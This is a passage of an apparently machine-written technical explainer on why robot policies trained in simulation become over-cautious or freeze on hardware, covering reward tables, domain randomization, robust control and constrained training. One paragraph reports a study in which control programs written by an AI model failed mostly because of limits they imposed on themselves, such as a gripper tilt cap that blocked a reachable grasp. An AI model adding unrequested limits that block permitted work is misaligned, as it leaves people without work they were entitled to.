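# Over-conservatism and freezing in robot policies transferred from simulation to hardware

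## What over-cautious robots do, and how they are trained

Many robots now learn to walk, drive and handle objects inside a computer simulation, and engineers then copy the result onto a physical machine. Some of these robots turn out more timid than their work requires. Roboticists call this over-conservatism: caution that costs speed or task success beyond what the hazards actually present require. Freezing is the extreme form, in which a robot stops, or keeps moving without getting anywhere, although a safe way to continue exists. (The phrase "freezing robot problem" comes from research on robots in crowds.)

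The mildest symptom of over-caution is slowness. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) presents a walking controller with adjustable risk tolerance for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. In simulation, the robot walked slowly on the cautious setting and got down steep stairs safely every time, while on the bold setting it fell on most attempts.

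Other robots will not approach an object or enter a space. When the same team commanded a physical ANYmal running the controller to walk up a 41 cm step, the robot made no attempt in 85.7% of trials with the cautious setting. Often it stood in front of the step, "unresponsive to its forward command".

Some robots stop altogether. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a standard navigation planner steering a robot among simulated pedestrians had few collisions, mainly because it was not moving. It repeatedly failed to find a feasible path and re-planned, and many trials ended in a timeout, with neither success nor collision. The planner used no learning, so freezing predates robot learning and is not limited to it. The learned policy in the same comparison had no timeouts, and its failures were collisions.

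### Policies, rewards and simulators

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In current work it is usually a neural network. The ANYmal policy takes in the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and speeds, its own previous action, a height map of the nearby ground and the operator's speed command, and outputs target positions for the joints. The training method, reinforcement learning, starts with a network that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over many trials so that it collects more reward, a running numerical score whose terms the designer chooses.

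The choice of reward terms matters a lot for how cautious a robot becomes. In the reward table of *CoRe-MoE* (2026), a walking controller for a humanoid robot, matching the commanded speed earns up to 2 points, matching the commanded turning rate earns up to 2, and being "alive" earns 3. Smaller terms deduct points for things like tilting. A humanoid that stands still when ordered to walk straight ahead gets the 3 points for being alive and the 2 for not turning, so before deductions it has at least five of the seven available points. The table also includes a "Don't wait" term that subtracts half a point whenever the robot has an order to move and stays below a minimum speed, presumably added because a robot had done this.

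A fall normally ends a simulated trial, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. The larger the share of reward that comes from survival alone, the less a risky step is worth. Schneider and colleagues saw the limiting case in simulation when they trained a comparison controller whose reward for following speed commands shrank as the caution setting increased. At the most cautious setting that reward was zero, and the robot learned to stop walking.

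The simulator is a program that computes, in small time steps, how the robot's body and its surroundings respond to each action. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives the practical reasons for training there. Simulated trials run in parallel and faster than real time, they reset automatically, and falls cause no damage, whereas a physical robot needs a person standing by. For *MorFiC* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, the researchers ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and completed 400 million time steps in about two hours on a laptop's graphics processor. At 5 milliseconds or more of simulated time per step, that is at least 23 days of continuous motion.

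### What changes on the physical robot

The simulator only approximates the physical robot and its surroundings, and roboticists call the differences the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys its sources. Real contact alternates between sticking and slipping in ways that simplified friction models miss. Masses and other physical parameters are hard to measure and change with wear. In most simulators a motor delivers the requested force at once, but a real motor lags, has dead zones, and weakens as the battery voltage drops. Messages between sensors, computer and motors arrive late or get lost. Real sensor noise depends on motion, temperature and lighting, but many simulators add plain random noise of fixed size.

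Which of these matters most depends on the robot. After many experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that motor behaviour and unmodelled delay mattered most. For a robot hand, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) puts contact physics and errors in perceiving the object alongside the motors.

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues notes that physical robots often have protective mechanisms that the simulator lacks, such as virtual walls or a routine that gradually stops the robot when messages stop arriving. These mechanisms can slow or stop a robot even if its policy is not at all cautious.

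Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on the real robot with no further training there. To measure how well a transfer went, the survey separates the reality gap, which is a property of the simulator, from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that creeps along equally in simulation and on the robot has a performance gap of zero, so the formula misses learned slowdown, the speed a policy gives up in simulation compared with a less cautious policy. Of the two kinds of slowdown, it reflects only transfer slowdown, the further speed lost when the same policy moves to hardware.

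### Two practices that aim at safe transfer

Domain randomization means training across many simulated versions of the world with varied physics, delays or sensor noise, in the hope that the real world will fall among them. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during learning and arguably achieved the first sim-to-real transfer. Current ranges are wide. In *CrossBFM* (2026), a study of humanoids, the training program adds or removes up to 3 kg at the pelvis, scales motor strength by up to 20% either way, sets foot friction between 0.3 and 1.2, varies the motor delay, and shoves the robot every one to three seconds.

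Randomization during training often determines whether a robot works. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained without randomization vibrated so strongly on the physical bicycle that it fell at once.

Training a policy across varied simulated conditions could be expected to make a robot timid, because the designer does not usually give the policy information about which conditions it is in. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fast gait earns 10 points on nine floors out of ten but falls immediately and earns nothing on the slippery tenth, for an average of 9, while a slow gait earns 9.2 on every floor. Training settles on the slow gait, and the robot keeps using it on a real floor, which may well be one of the nine where the fast gait is better. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) cites such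 "conservative behaviors" to explain why policies trained over excessively wide ranges do worse under ordinary conditions.

Randomization does not always slow a policy, though. The bicycle policy trained without randomization was slightly slower in simulation than its randomized counterpart, and speed losses measured elsewhere vary considerably. Some of the caution is also clearly useful. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), randomization led the policy to keep the robot's feet a safe distance from the edge when preparing to jump a gap of up to a metre, and the robot could recover from a misstep.

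In training under safety constraints, the designer tracks a second quantity beside the reward, called the cost, which rises with unsafe events such as collisions, and sets a limit on it. Training then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its accumulated cost under the limit. (A safety filter, by contrast, leaves the policy unchanged and alters its actions at run time when they appear unsafe.) Constrained training can make a robot over-cautious because doing nothing causes no collisions and so satisfies almost any limit. Only the reward encourages progress, and if the policy has not yet found a safe way to do the task, the easiest way to stay under the limit is to do less of it.

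The ANYmal dial belongs to a related family of methods. Schneider and colleagues trained the part of the system that predicts future reward to predict the distribution of possible outcomes, rather than only the average as is usual. The dial sets how heavily the worse outcomes count. The researchers varied its setting at random throughout training, so one network covers every setting and an operator can change how much risk the robot takes without retraining.

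Robust control, which designs controllers for imperfectly known machines, faced the same trade-off before simulation-trained networks became common on robots. Its classic method is to define a set of ways the machine might behave and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. Enlarging the set makes the worst case worse and the plan more cautious. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which builds on Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 formulation, identifies the main challenge as choosing a set that keeps the problem solvable "without being overly conservative". The worst-case assumption is also often false. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a drone in wind. The wind does not respond to what the drone does, so planning as if it were an opponent may reduce performance for no benefit.

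Ordinary domain randomization is less conservative than this method because it optimizes for average performance across the varied simulations rather than for the worst case. How cautious it makes a robot should therefore depend heavily on how much reward the robot loses by failing, and so on the reward table.

### Caution, inability and good reasons to stop

A robot standing in front of a step looks the same whatever the cause, but the step experiment shows that the cause matters. At 41 cm, the neutral and bold settings tried every time and always failed. Since no setting ever climbed that step, the cautious robot lost nothing by staying put, and its refusals were not over-conservatism by the definition above.

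At 27 cm, the robot succeeded in 62.5% of trials on the bold setting, so it was physically capable of the climb. On the cautious setting it still refused in 25% of trials, and those refusals may have been over-conservative. But it also attempted the climb and failed in half of the cautious trials, and it succeeded less often on the neutral setting than on the cautious one. Each percentage comes from only seven or eight trials, so a single trial changes a figure by 12 points or more, and the ordering of the settings is weak evidence.

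A robot is sometimes clearly right to stop short of its target. In *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), a legged robot uses one foot as a hand. When researchers moved the foot's target into an obstacle, the policy kept the foot to one side, which was correct even though it made the tracking error large.

Penalizing hesitation can also go wrong. *TASC* (2026) penalized its service robot as heavily for a timeout as for a collision. In simulation the robot rarely timed out, but it collided in 17.4% of trials with ten pedestrians around it. The paper notes that among real people, a temporary stop would be a safer failure than a collision.

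An incompetent policy is harder to recognize because it can look exactly like a cautious one, even though it isn't avoiding anything. Muratore and colleagues point out that simulators often underestimate friction, so the policy's motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. Aljalbout and colleagues list freezing and slowdown among the possible symptoms of communication delay, but they give no measurements.

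Training itself can cause such defects. Six of eight retrained policies in *TASC* stood still when no pedestrian was present, although all eight navigated normally with one or more. Caution is an unlikely explanation, since there was nobody to hit. Very wide randomization can also produce a bad policy. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), a study of robot arms, training over very wide parameter ranges was much harder and more likely to fail. Ibarz and colleagues add that a larger network often recovers performance lost to varied training. Where it does, the original policy probably lacked capacity and wasn't being cautious.

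Success rates alone rarely show whether a robot failed because it was too cautious. In *Passing Through Narrow Gaps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a physical robot using its existing behaviours got through a narrow wooden doorway in none of 15 trials. With a learned gap-crossing behaviour that an operator switched on by hand, it got through in 73.3% of trials. The doorway was therefore passable, but these results don't show whether the existing behaviours kept too much clearance or just steered badly.

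A more informative record would trace each stop to the check that caused it. *SEAR* (2026) comes close, for physical robots running control programs written by AI models. It sorts failed and partial trials into those where the task was physically impossible, those where a guard or motion planner blocked the movement, and those where the program ran into a limit written into its own code. One program limited the gripper's tilt to 15 degrees and so rejected a banana 60 cm away that a tilted grasp could have reached. For programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 42 of the 47 failed or partial trials traced back to how the program was written. Simulation-trained networks contain no explicit rule to look up, so researchers have to infer the cause by comparing the same policy in simulation and on hardware, comparing it with a less cautious policy on the same task, and finding independent evidence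 that a safe path existed.

Few studies make all of these comparisons, so in many reported cases it is unclear whether a real robot is slow or stuck because its training made it safer or because something was lost in the transfer to hardware.

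## How training over many simulated worlds slows a policy

A robot trained across varied simulated physics may move slowly because of its training objective, even if nothing is lost in the transfer to hardware. How much training slows it depends mostly on how harsh the designer makes the worst simulated conditions and how much reward the robot loses when it fails.

### The average and the worst case

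At the start of each simulated trial, the training program draws a set of physical parameters, such as friction, masses and delays, and it usually keeps them fixed until the trial ends. Call one such set $\xi$, and call the distribution it comes from $p(\xi)$. If $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in the world with parameters $\xi$, then domain randomization, as Muratore and colleagues write it, looks for the policy that maximizes

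$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J(\pi, \xi)\,\big]$$

Robust control looks instead for the policy that maximizes the result in the worst world of a set $\Xi$:

$$\min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi, \xi)$$

The worst-case formula ignores how likely each world is, so one very slippery floor can determine the result even if such floors are very rare. Some methods fall between the average and the worst case. Muratore and colleagues describe a 2017 method that maximizes a lower quantile of the reward, roughly how well the policy does in its poorer trials, but its designers tested it only in simulation. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the cost can make constrained training similarly pessimistic.

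Both formulas select a single policy for all the worlds, and a policy acts the same way in any two worlds that give it the same observations. A wheeled robot rolling at a steady speed over dry concrete gets nearly the same sensor readings as one rolling over wet tile, at least until it brakes. Unless the robot has some way to detect the difference, training can only produce a policy that drives at the same speed on both.

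### A robot that must stop within a metre

Suppose a robot drives where an obstacle may appear 1 m ahead, so that it must always be able to stop within a distance $d$ of 1 m. Friction $\mu$ limits its braking to $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and its highest safe speed is therefore

$$v = \sqrt{2 \mu g d}$$

A robot that must stop within one metre can travel at up to 3.43 m/s on a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. The designer does not know the real friction and trains on values from 0.2 to 1.0. If the penalty for crashing is high enough, the policy keeps to the speed that is safe on the slipperiest training floor, 1.98 m/s, which is 42% below the real limit. At that speed the robot would stop on the real floor in 33 cm. Training on values from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 3.13 m/s, which is 9% below the limit.

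These are the speeds a worst-case method would choose. To see when averaging gives the same answer, let the reward be the speed minus a crash penalty $C$ times the probability of a crash, $P(v)$. Let the training frictions be uniform between 0.2 and 1.0, and let the robot's top speed be 4.43 m/s, which is the safe speed on the grippiest floor. A robot moving at speed $v$ crashes on every floor with friction below $v^2/2gd$, so for speeds between 1.98 and 4.43 m/s

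$$P(v) = \frac{v^2/(2gd) - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The reward $v - C\,P(v)$ then rises with speed at the rate $1 - Cv/7.85$, so it peaks at $v = 7.85/C$. Raising $C$ lowers this best speed until it reaches 1.98 m/s at $C = 3.96$. A larger penalty doesn't lower it further, because at 1.98 m/s the robot doesn't crash on any of the training floors. The averaging policy is therefore exactly as slow as the worst-case policy for any $C$ above about 4.

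| Crash penalty $C$ | Speed that training settles on | Share of training floors with a crash | Stopping distance on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.92 m/s | 73% | 1.31 m (crash) |
| 2.5 | 3.14 m/s | 38% | 0.84 m |
| 3 | 2.62 m/s | 19% | 0.58 m |
| 4 or more | 1.98 m/s | 0% | 0.33 m |

A penalty of 4 is mild, since the robot earns more than that by driving at its top speed, and a designer who seriously wants to avoid crashes would probably set it much higher. A penalty of about 2.29 would give 3.43 m/s, the right speed for the real floor, but to choose that number the designer would have to know the friction already and accept a policy that crashes on half of the training floors.

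Ending the trial at a fall has a similar effect, even without an explicit penalty. If a crash forfeits the whole trial's reward, training maximizes $v\,(1 - P(v))$, and the best speed is 2.56 m/s. If the policy also earns a bonus $b$ for staying "alive", training maximizes $(v + b)(1 - P(v))$, and the best speed drops to the worst-case 1.98 m/s once the bonus is worth as much as 1.98 m/s of speed. Some real reward tables give more for being alive than for matching the commanded speed, but their speed terms have a different shape, so this exact threshold would not apply to them.

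When the crash penalty is high, the policy's speed depends only on the lowest friction in the training range. Training on frictions from 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same 1.98 m/s as training on 0.2 to 1.0. Training on 0.5 to 0.7 gives a faster policy only because the most slippery floor in that range has more grip. Training on this narrow range is no less pessimistic, since the averaging policy matches the worst-case speed from a penalty of only about 0.63. This happens at a low penalty because each small increase in speed causes crashes on a larger share of the floors than it would in a wider range.

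The example also suggests why measured speed losses vary so much. If an operator orders this robot to drive at 1.5 m/s, the wide-range and narrow-range policies both do so, and no loss appears. This kind of caution should mostly show up in tests near the robot's limits.

### A quadruped that lost 0.2 m/s

The clearest hardware measurement comes from *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), in which Xie, Da and colleagues trained controllers for the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. They trained some with fixed physics. For others, they varied the simulated robot's mass by up to 20% either way, its inertia by up to 50%, and the stiffness of its motors' response, and added a control delay of up to 20 milliseconds. The top trotting speed was 1.1 m/s without randomization and 0.9 m/s with it, "both in simulation and on the physical robot".

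The slowdown learned in training was 0.2 m/s, or 18%, and transfer to the robot added none, to the one decimal place the researchers report. Running the two policies side by side in simulation would have shown the loss before any test on the robot. The researchers don't report the number of trials or the spread of the two speeds, so part of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

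The benefit of randomization is less clear. To test robustness, the researchers increased the load, delay, sideways push or slope, one at a time, until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds. Their full comparison with and without randomization used policies they had deliberately handicapped, either by removing the estimate of body velocity or by making the motors much stiffer. In simulation, randomization raised the longest delay the robot could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds without the velocity estimate, and from 17 to 41 milliseconds with the stiff motors, but the physical robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. Without the velocity estimate, the randomized policy could carry 9 kg before falling and withstood a sideways push of 13 newtons, compared with 18 kg and 22 newtons for the unrandomized policy.

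These policies gained tolerance to a delay the robot did not have and lost some tolerance to loads and pushes. Xie and colleagues call such policies over-conservative, which seems fair, although they report the speed loss for the normal trotting policy and the robustness figures for the handicapped ones. A robot that stays upright while ignoring the speed command also gets full marks on their robustness test, so the test does not penalize slow policies.

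### Cars and drones near their limits

Racing should show the effect strongly, since a racing policy is meant to use all the available grip. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained a one-eighth-scale car to lap a 17-metre track as fast as possible. At the start of each trial, the simulator multiplied parameters of the car model by a random factor centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 2%, 5% or 10%. Even at the widest setting, friction stayed within 10% of its measured value in about two trials out of three, a small variation compared with the friction ranges common in walking robots.

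The researchers ran 20 laps at each setting and measured lap time and off-track error, which reflects how far the car strayed beyond the edge of the track and for how long. As they widened the variation in friction, lap times tended to rise and off-track error fell, which looks like a trade of speed for safety. But when they varied all the parameters of the car model, including mass, inertia and weight distribution, both lap times and off-track error were higher than with friction alone. They settled on varying only friction, by 2%.

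The researchers drove the car both in simulation and on a physical track, and they do not say which they used for these laps. The lap times they clearly label as hardware results come from other comparisons. The evidence from physical drones is firmer. Ferede and colleagues raced two quadcopters of different sizes and also found that more randomization made flight more robust but slower.

### A humanoid with three widths of randomization

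*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares three randomization ranges on TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid weighing about 100 kg. In the narrow range, the simulator scaled the masses of the robot's parts by 0.8 to 1.2 and delayed commands by up to 5 milliseconds. The wide range used factors from 0.4 to 1.6 and delays of up to 15 milliseconds, and the reference range lay between the two. The typical error in forward speed was 0.2013 m/s for the reference range, 0.2651 m/s for the wide one and 0.3452 m/s for the narrow one.

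These figures almost certainly come from simulation. The researchers trained their policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, as a stand-in for reality. The randomized policy's forward error in that test was also 0.2013 m/s. This is a root-mean-square error, which is the same whether the robot goes too fast or too slowly by a given amount, so on its own it does not show that the wide range made the robot slow.

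The same study also measured walking speed in a separate simulated test. Commanded to walk forward at 0.8 m/s under normal conditions, the policy trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.42 m/s, while a policy trained with the study's own method averaged 0.83 m/s. That method adds disturbances to the joint forces and leaves friction and masses unchanged. A small neural network with random weights generates the disturbances from the robot's state. The 0.42 m/s average is hard to reconcile with the 0.2013 m/s error, because a robot that averages 0.42 m/s under a steady command of 0.8 m/s has an error of at least 0.38 m/s. The two tests presumably used different sequences of commands.

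The slowness did not show up on the physical robot. The researchers ramped the forward command up to 0.5 m/s and back down on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, and policies from all the training methods followed it about equally well. When they added weight to the robot and had it walk at 0.4 m/s over a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell. The simulator had not varied the softness of the ground, and any caution these policies had learned did not keep them from falling on the mat.

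### Too little randomization

In the humanoid comparison, error was 71% higher with the narrow range than with the reference range, and 32% higher with the wide range. The narrow range probably did worse than the wide one because it did not cover some of the differences between the two simulators.

In the stopping example, if the designer trains on frictions from 0.5 to 0.7 and the real floor has a friction of 0.4, a robot driving at 3.13 m/s needs 1.25 m to stop, and it crashes. Since too narrow a range can break the robot and too wide a range makes it slow, a designer who isn't sure of the real conditions has good reason to choose the wide range. Some over-conservatism is probably a result of that choice.

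Training with no randomization is riskier still, as the falls in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* showed. In a simulated test in *GzDRL* (2026), a drone had to balance an upright pendulum, and the simulator varied its mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with this variation earned an average reward of 643, and the policy trained without it earned 440.

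The same study describes the randomized drone as having learned "more conservatively", because it earned a reward of 398 during training while the other drone earned 428. This is weak evidence of caution, because the standard deviations were above 130 and the randomized drone trained under harder conditions, which would have lowered its reward even if it had flown just as boldly.

But randomization isn't always necessary. The unrandomized Laikago policies transferred to the physical robot without further training. There, the trotting policy carried 10 kg and tolerated a 16-millisecond delay, about what the simulation had predicted, although it climbed a slope of only 4 degrees, compared with 11 in simulation. An earlier team had failed to transfer policies directly to the same robot model. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to giving their policy an estimate of the body's velocity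 and making its motors respond softly. When they removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways, and adding randomization did not fix this.

### Measuring the robot first

The most direct remedy is to reduce the uncertainty before randomizing over it. In system identification, engineers record how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recordings. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends doing this first, then randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty, using plausible ranges and respecting the links between parameters. For example, a heavier body normally has more inertia. In the stopping example, a measurement good enough to narrow the range from 0.2–1.0 to 0.5–0.7 recovers 1.15 of the 1.45 m/s lost.

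Czechmanowski and colleagues tested part of this on hardware. They fitted a model of the car's tyres, steering and motor to 36 minutes of expert driving. The model included the lag between a steering command and the wheels turning. They trained one policy in a simulator with this model and a second in a simulator without the steering and motor lags, then raced both on the real track. The first policy averaged 5.77 seconds a lap over 20 laps. The second averaged 6.79 seconds, about 18% slower, because it began steering too late.

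The slower policy's simulator was wrong about the steering. Fixing the simulator would make the policy faster, but narrowing the randomization might not. Judged only by its speed and off-track error, which was 0.0012 metre-seconds per lap against 0.0022 for the faster policy, it could be mistaken for a cautious policy that gives up speed to stay on the track.

Measurement is a limited remedy because it takes time on the robot and some parameters change. Friction on the race track changed with temperature and dust, so the team still varied it a little in simulation. Muratore and colleagues describe a similar result from 2018 for a three-fingered manipulator. A policy trained on a single, carefully measured model did transfer to the hardware, but policies trained on a collection of models coped better with errors in the model.

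*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) examines how much of a team's limited robot time should go to measurement. Each trial on the target system can be used either to estimate its physics more accurately or to justify training over a broader range of simulated physics. The study varies the number of measurement trials and the width of the range independently to measure the trade-off between them.

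### Randomizing fewer things, and widening gradually

Xie and colleagues argue for randomizing only the parameters whose errors actually cause failures. They tested this with delay, the one parameter for which randomization had clearly helped. Policies trained without any randomization failed once the delay passed 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with only delay varied handled up to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The paper does not report that policy's top speed, so it is unclear whether it regained the lost 0.2 m/s. The racing car results offer some support for selective randomization, since varying friction alone gave better laps than varying everything.

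Keeping the list short also reduces computation. Muratore and colleagues point out that the effort of estimating average performance grows exponentially with the number of randomized parameters. But choosing the right parameters takes knowledge of the robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that results can be very sensitive to the choice of parameters and ranges, and that engineers usually have to tune them by hand for each problem. It adds, citing earlier work, that heavy randomization may do worse than mild or targeted randomization.

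Another approach is to begin with a narrow range and widen it during training. OpenAI used a version of this in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the method pushed out the limits of each parameter separately until the reward dropped by more than a preset amount. The network learns the task under easy conditions before it has to cope with difficult physics. This avoids one problem with wide ranges, which is that training may never succeed.

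The stopping rule also limits how much average reward the designer gives up. In the stopping example, suppose training starts at a friction of 0.6 with a high crash penalty and stops widening the friction range once the reward has fallen by 10%. The lower limit would then settle near 0.49, and the robot would drive at 3.09 m/s. But this works only if the starting point is about right, so the designer still needs a measurement. The rule also responds only to simulated reward, so it doesn't account for how much variation the real robot will meet.

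In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) kept the range of conditions the same but changed how often each one comes up. In a simulated moon landing, they found that sampling all engine strengths equally often produced policies that failed with weak engines. Their method learns which conditions make the policy behave most differently from a reference case and trains on those more often. This made landings better and more consistent in simulation, and the team also reports more consistent policies on real robot arms. The effect on speed is harder to predict. Training more on the difficult conditions moves the average toward the worst case, and in the stopping example it would push the robot toward 1.98 m/s sooner.

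### Giving the policy a memory

All of these remedies try to make the set of worlds smaller or better, but the policy must still behave the same way in every world. A policy with memory can instead adapt to the world it is in. Suppose the robot in the stopping example starts at 1.98 m/s, brakes briefly, and calculates the friction from how quickly it slows. On the real floor, it can then drive at 3.43 m/s. Averaged over all floors with friction from 0.2 to 1.0, it could drive at 3.36 m/s, ignoring the time the test takes, so the wide range would barely slow it. In practice, designers give a policy memory by feeding it its recent observations or by using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next.

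Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out the theory. In their model, the simulator contains $M$ possible worlds, one of which is the real one. Each training trial takes place in one of them, picked at random, and the policy may use everything that has happened so far in the trial. They measure the result by the gap

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

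where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the total reward the policy earns in the real world and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is what the best possible policy for the real world would earn. Unlike the performance gap, this measure captures learned slowdown, but nobody can compute it on a real robot without knowing what the best policy there would achieve.

For the core of the proof, suppose some policy loses at most $L$ in each of the $M$ worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. Training on the average finds the policy with the smallest total loss over all $M$ worlds, so that policy's total is at most $M \times L$. Since no single loss can be negative, its loss in any one world, including the real one, is also at most $M \times L$. The remaining step is to find a policy with a small $L$. When the worlds are clearly distinguishable, a policy can first take actions whose results differ between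 worlds, rule out the worlds that don't fit, and then behave optimally for the one that is left, as in the brake test.

Over a trial of $H$ steps, a policy's loss is at most proportional to $H$. Chen and colleagues show that with memory the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, or more slowly if the worlds are clearly distinguishable. At the $\sqrt{H}$ rate, a policy loses about ten times as much in total over a trial a hundred times as long, which is a tenth as much per step. Without memory there is no such guarantee, and in the worst case the policy keeps losing the same amount at every step. Memory helps less in a short trial, because the robot spends a larger share of it finding out which world it is in.

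Even with memory, the bound grows with the number of simulated worlds. When there are infinitely many, as with any continuous range of friction, the bound depends on how often training visits worlds close to the real one. A wider range loosens the bound because training visits those worlds less often. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible policy and that the real world is among the simulated ones. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, notes that all known bounds of this kind require a finite set of actions, but most robots choose from a continuous range.

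Experiments support the idea less firmly than theory does. Czechmanowski and colleagues blame their car's caution on its lack of memory, but they did not train a car with memory to check. Muratore and colleagues cite a 2021 two-legged robot whose designers considered its recurrent network pivotal in getting it to walk on hardware. That is evidence about whether the robot could walk at all, not about how much speed memory restored. The humanoid policies already had a recurrent network, and the wide range still gave a larger error than the reference range. The width of the range evidently still mattered with memory, although the comparison included no policy without it.

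A policy with memory can also fail when the real world is unlike any of the simulated ones. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), Yu, Liu and Turk trained a simulated one-legged hopper in one physics simulator and moved it to another that handled contact differently. A policy that used its last ten observations did not transfer well, even with some further training in the new simulator. They instead trained a family of policies, each tuned to particular physics, then tried members of it in the new simulator and kept the one that earned the most reward. This worked when training had varied five or ten parameters, but not when it had varied only two. All of their tests were in simulation. On a physical robot, searching the family would mean running both bold and cautious policies, and some of those trials would end in falls.

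The theory assumes that danger is absent. Chen and colleagues require that the robot can get from any situation to any other in a limited time, and they prove that without this condition the loss can again grow in proportion to the length of the trial. A fall that damages the robot or ends the trial breaks the condition. In the stopping example, the brake test is safe only because the robot does it at 1.98 m/s, the speed of the worst-case policy. A robot with memory therefore still has to start cautiously, and if the floor changes every few metres, it may spend much of its time at that speed.

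## How safety penalties and constraints teach a robot to do less

In the stopping example, the robot's speed depended on a crash penalty that the designer had to guess. Constrained training replaces that guess with a limit on the accumulated cost, called the budget $d$. The formal name for the resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on the robot's action.) As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write it as

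$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward, as before, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the average total cost. The limit applies only to the average. Suppose each time step of contact with an obstacle costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a policy meets the limit if it touches an obstacle for one time step in one of every ten trials, or for a hundred time steps in one of every thousand.

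### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. It combines reward and cost into a single score,

$$L(\pi, \nu) = J(\pi) - \nu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier $\nu$ is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. Training improves the policy for the current price, then updates the price, and repeats:

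$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \nu + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big\}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small. While the cost exceeds the budget, the multiplier rises and the best-scoring policy becomes more cautious. Once the cost drops below the budget, the multiplier falls.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot driving at $v$ metres per second earns a reward of $10v$ and incurs a cost of $8v^2$. Its top speed is 2 m/s and its cost budget is 2. When the multiplier on the cost is zero, the best speed is 2 m/s and the cost is 32. With a step size of 0.02, the first update raises the multiplier to 0.6, which lowers the best speed to 1.04 m/s and the cost to 8.7. The next update raises the multiplier to 0.73 and lowers the speed to 0.85 m/s. The process settles at a multiplier of 1.25 and a speed of 0.5 m/s, where the cost equals the budget and the reward has fallen from 20 to 5. Raising the budget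 slightly would increase the reward by about 1.25 per unit of budget.

In real training, an untrained network crashes constantly, so the multiplier climbs fast before the policy has learned the task. It comes down slowly, because even a policy with no cost lowers it by only $\eta d$ per update. In the example that is 0.04, so it takes fifteen updates of standing still to undo the first rise. If the budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes, citing earlier work, that Lagrangian training often enforces the limit before the policy has converged, which hinders exploration and lowers the reward.

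Some methods don't use a multiplier. CRPO, one of the methods that As and colleagues use, estimates the cost before each update. If the cost is over budget, the update only reduces cost. Otherwise, it only increases reward. This probably has a similar bias early in training, since updates made over budget ignore the task.

### Why standing still scores well

In the race-car task of As and colleagues, the cost is the car's kinetic energy for each time step in which it touches an obstacle, plus 1 for each time step outside the arena. A car parked at its starting point incurs no cost. The energy term also favours slow cars, since a contact at half the speed adds a quarter as much cost per time step. Standing still incurs a cost only if something can run into the robot or if the designer penalises lack of progress.

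A policy that moves is a better solution than one that stands still if it stays within the safety budget and collects more reward. But training can find the motionless policy early and get stuck there, because a robot that doesn't move gathers no experience of moving safely. The reward for standing can also be so high that no walking policy scores better.

Walking rewards often have this flaw. A common form pays up to 1 point for matching the commanded speed:

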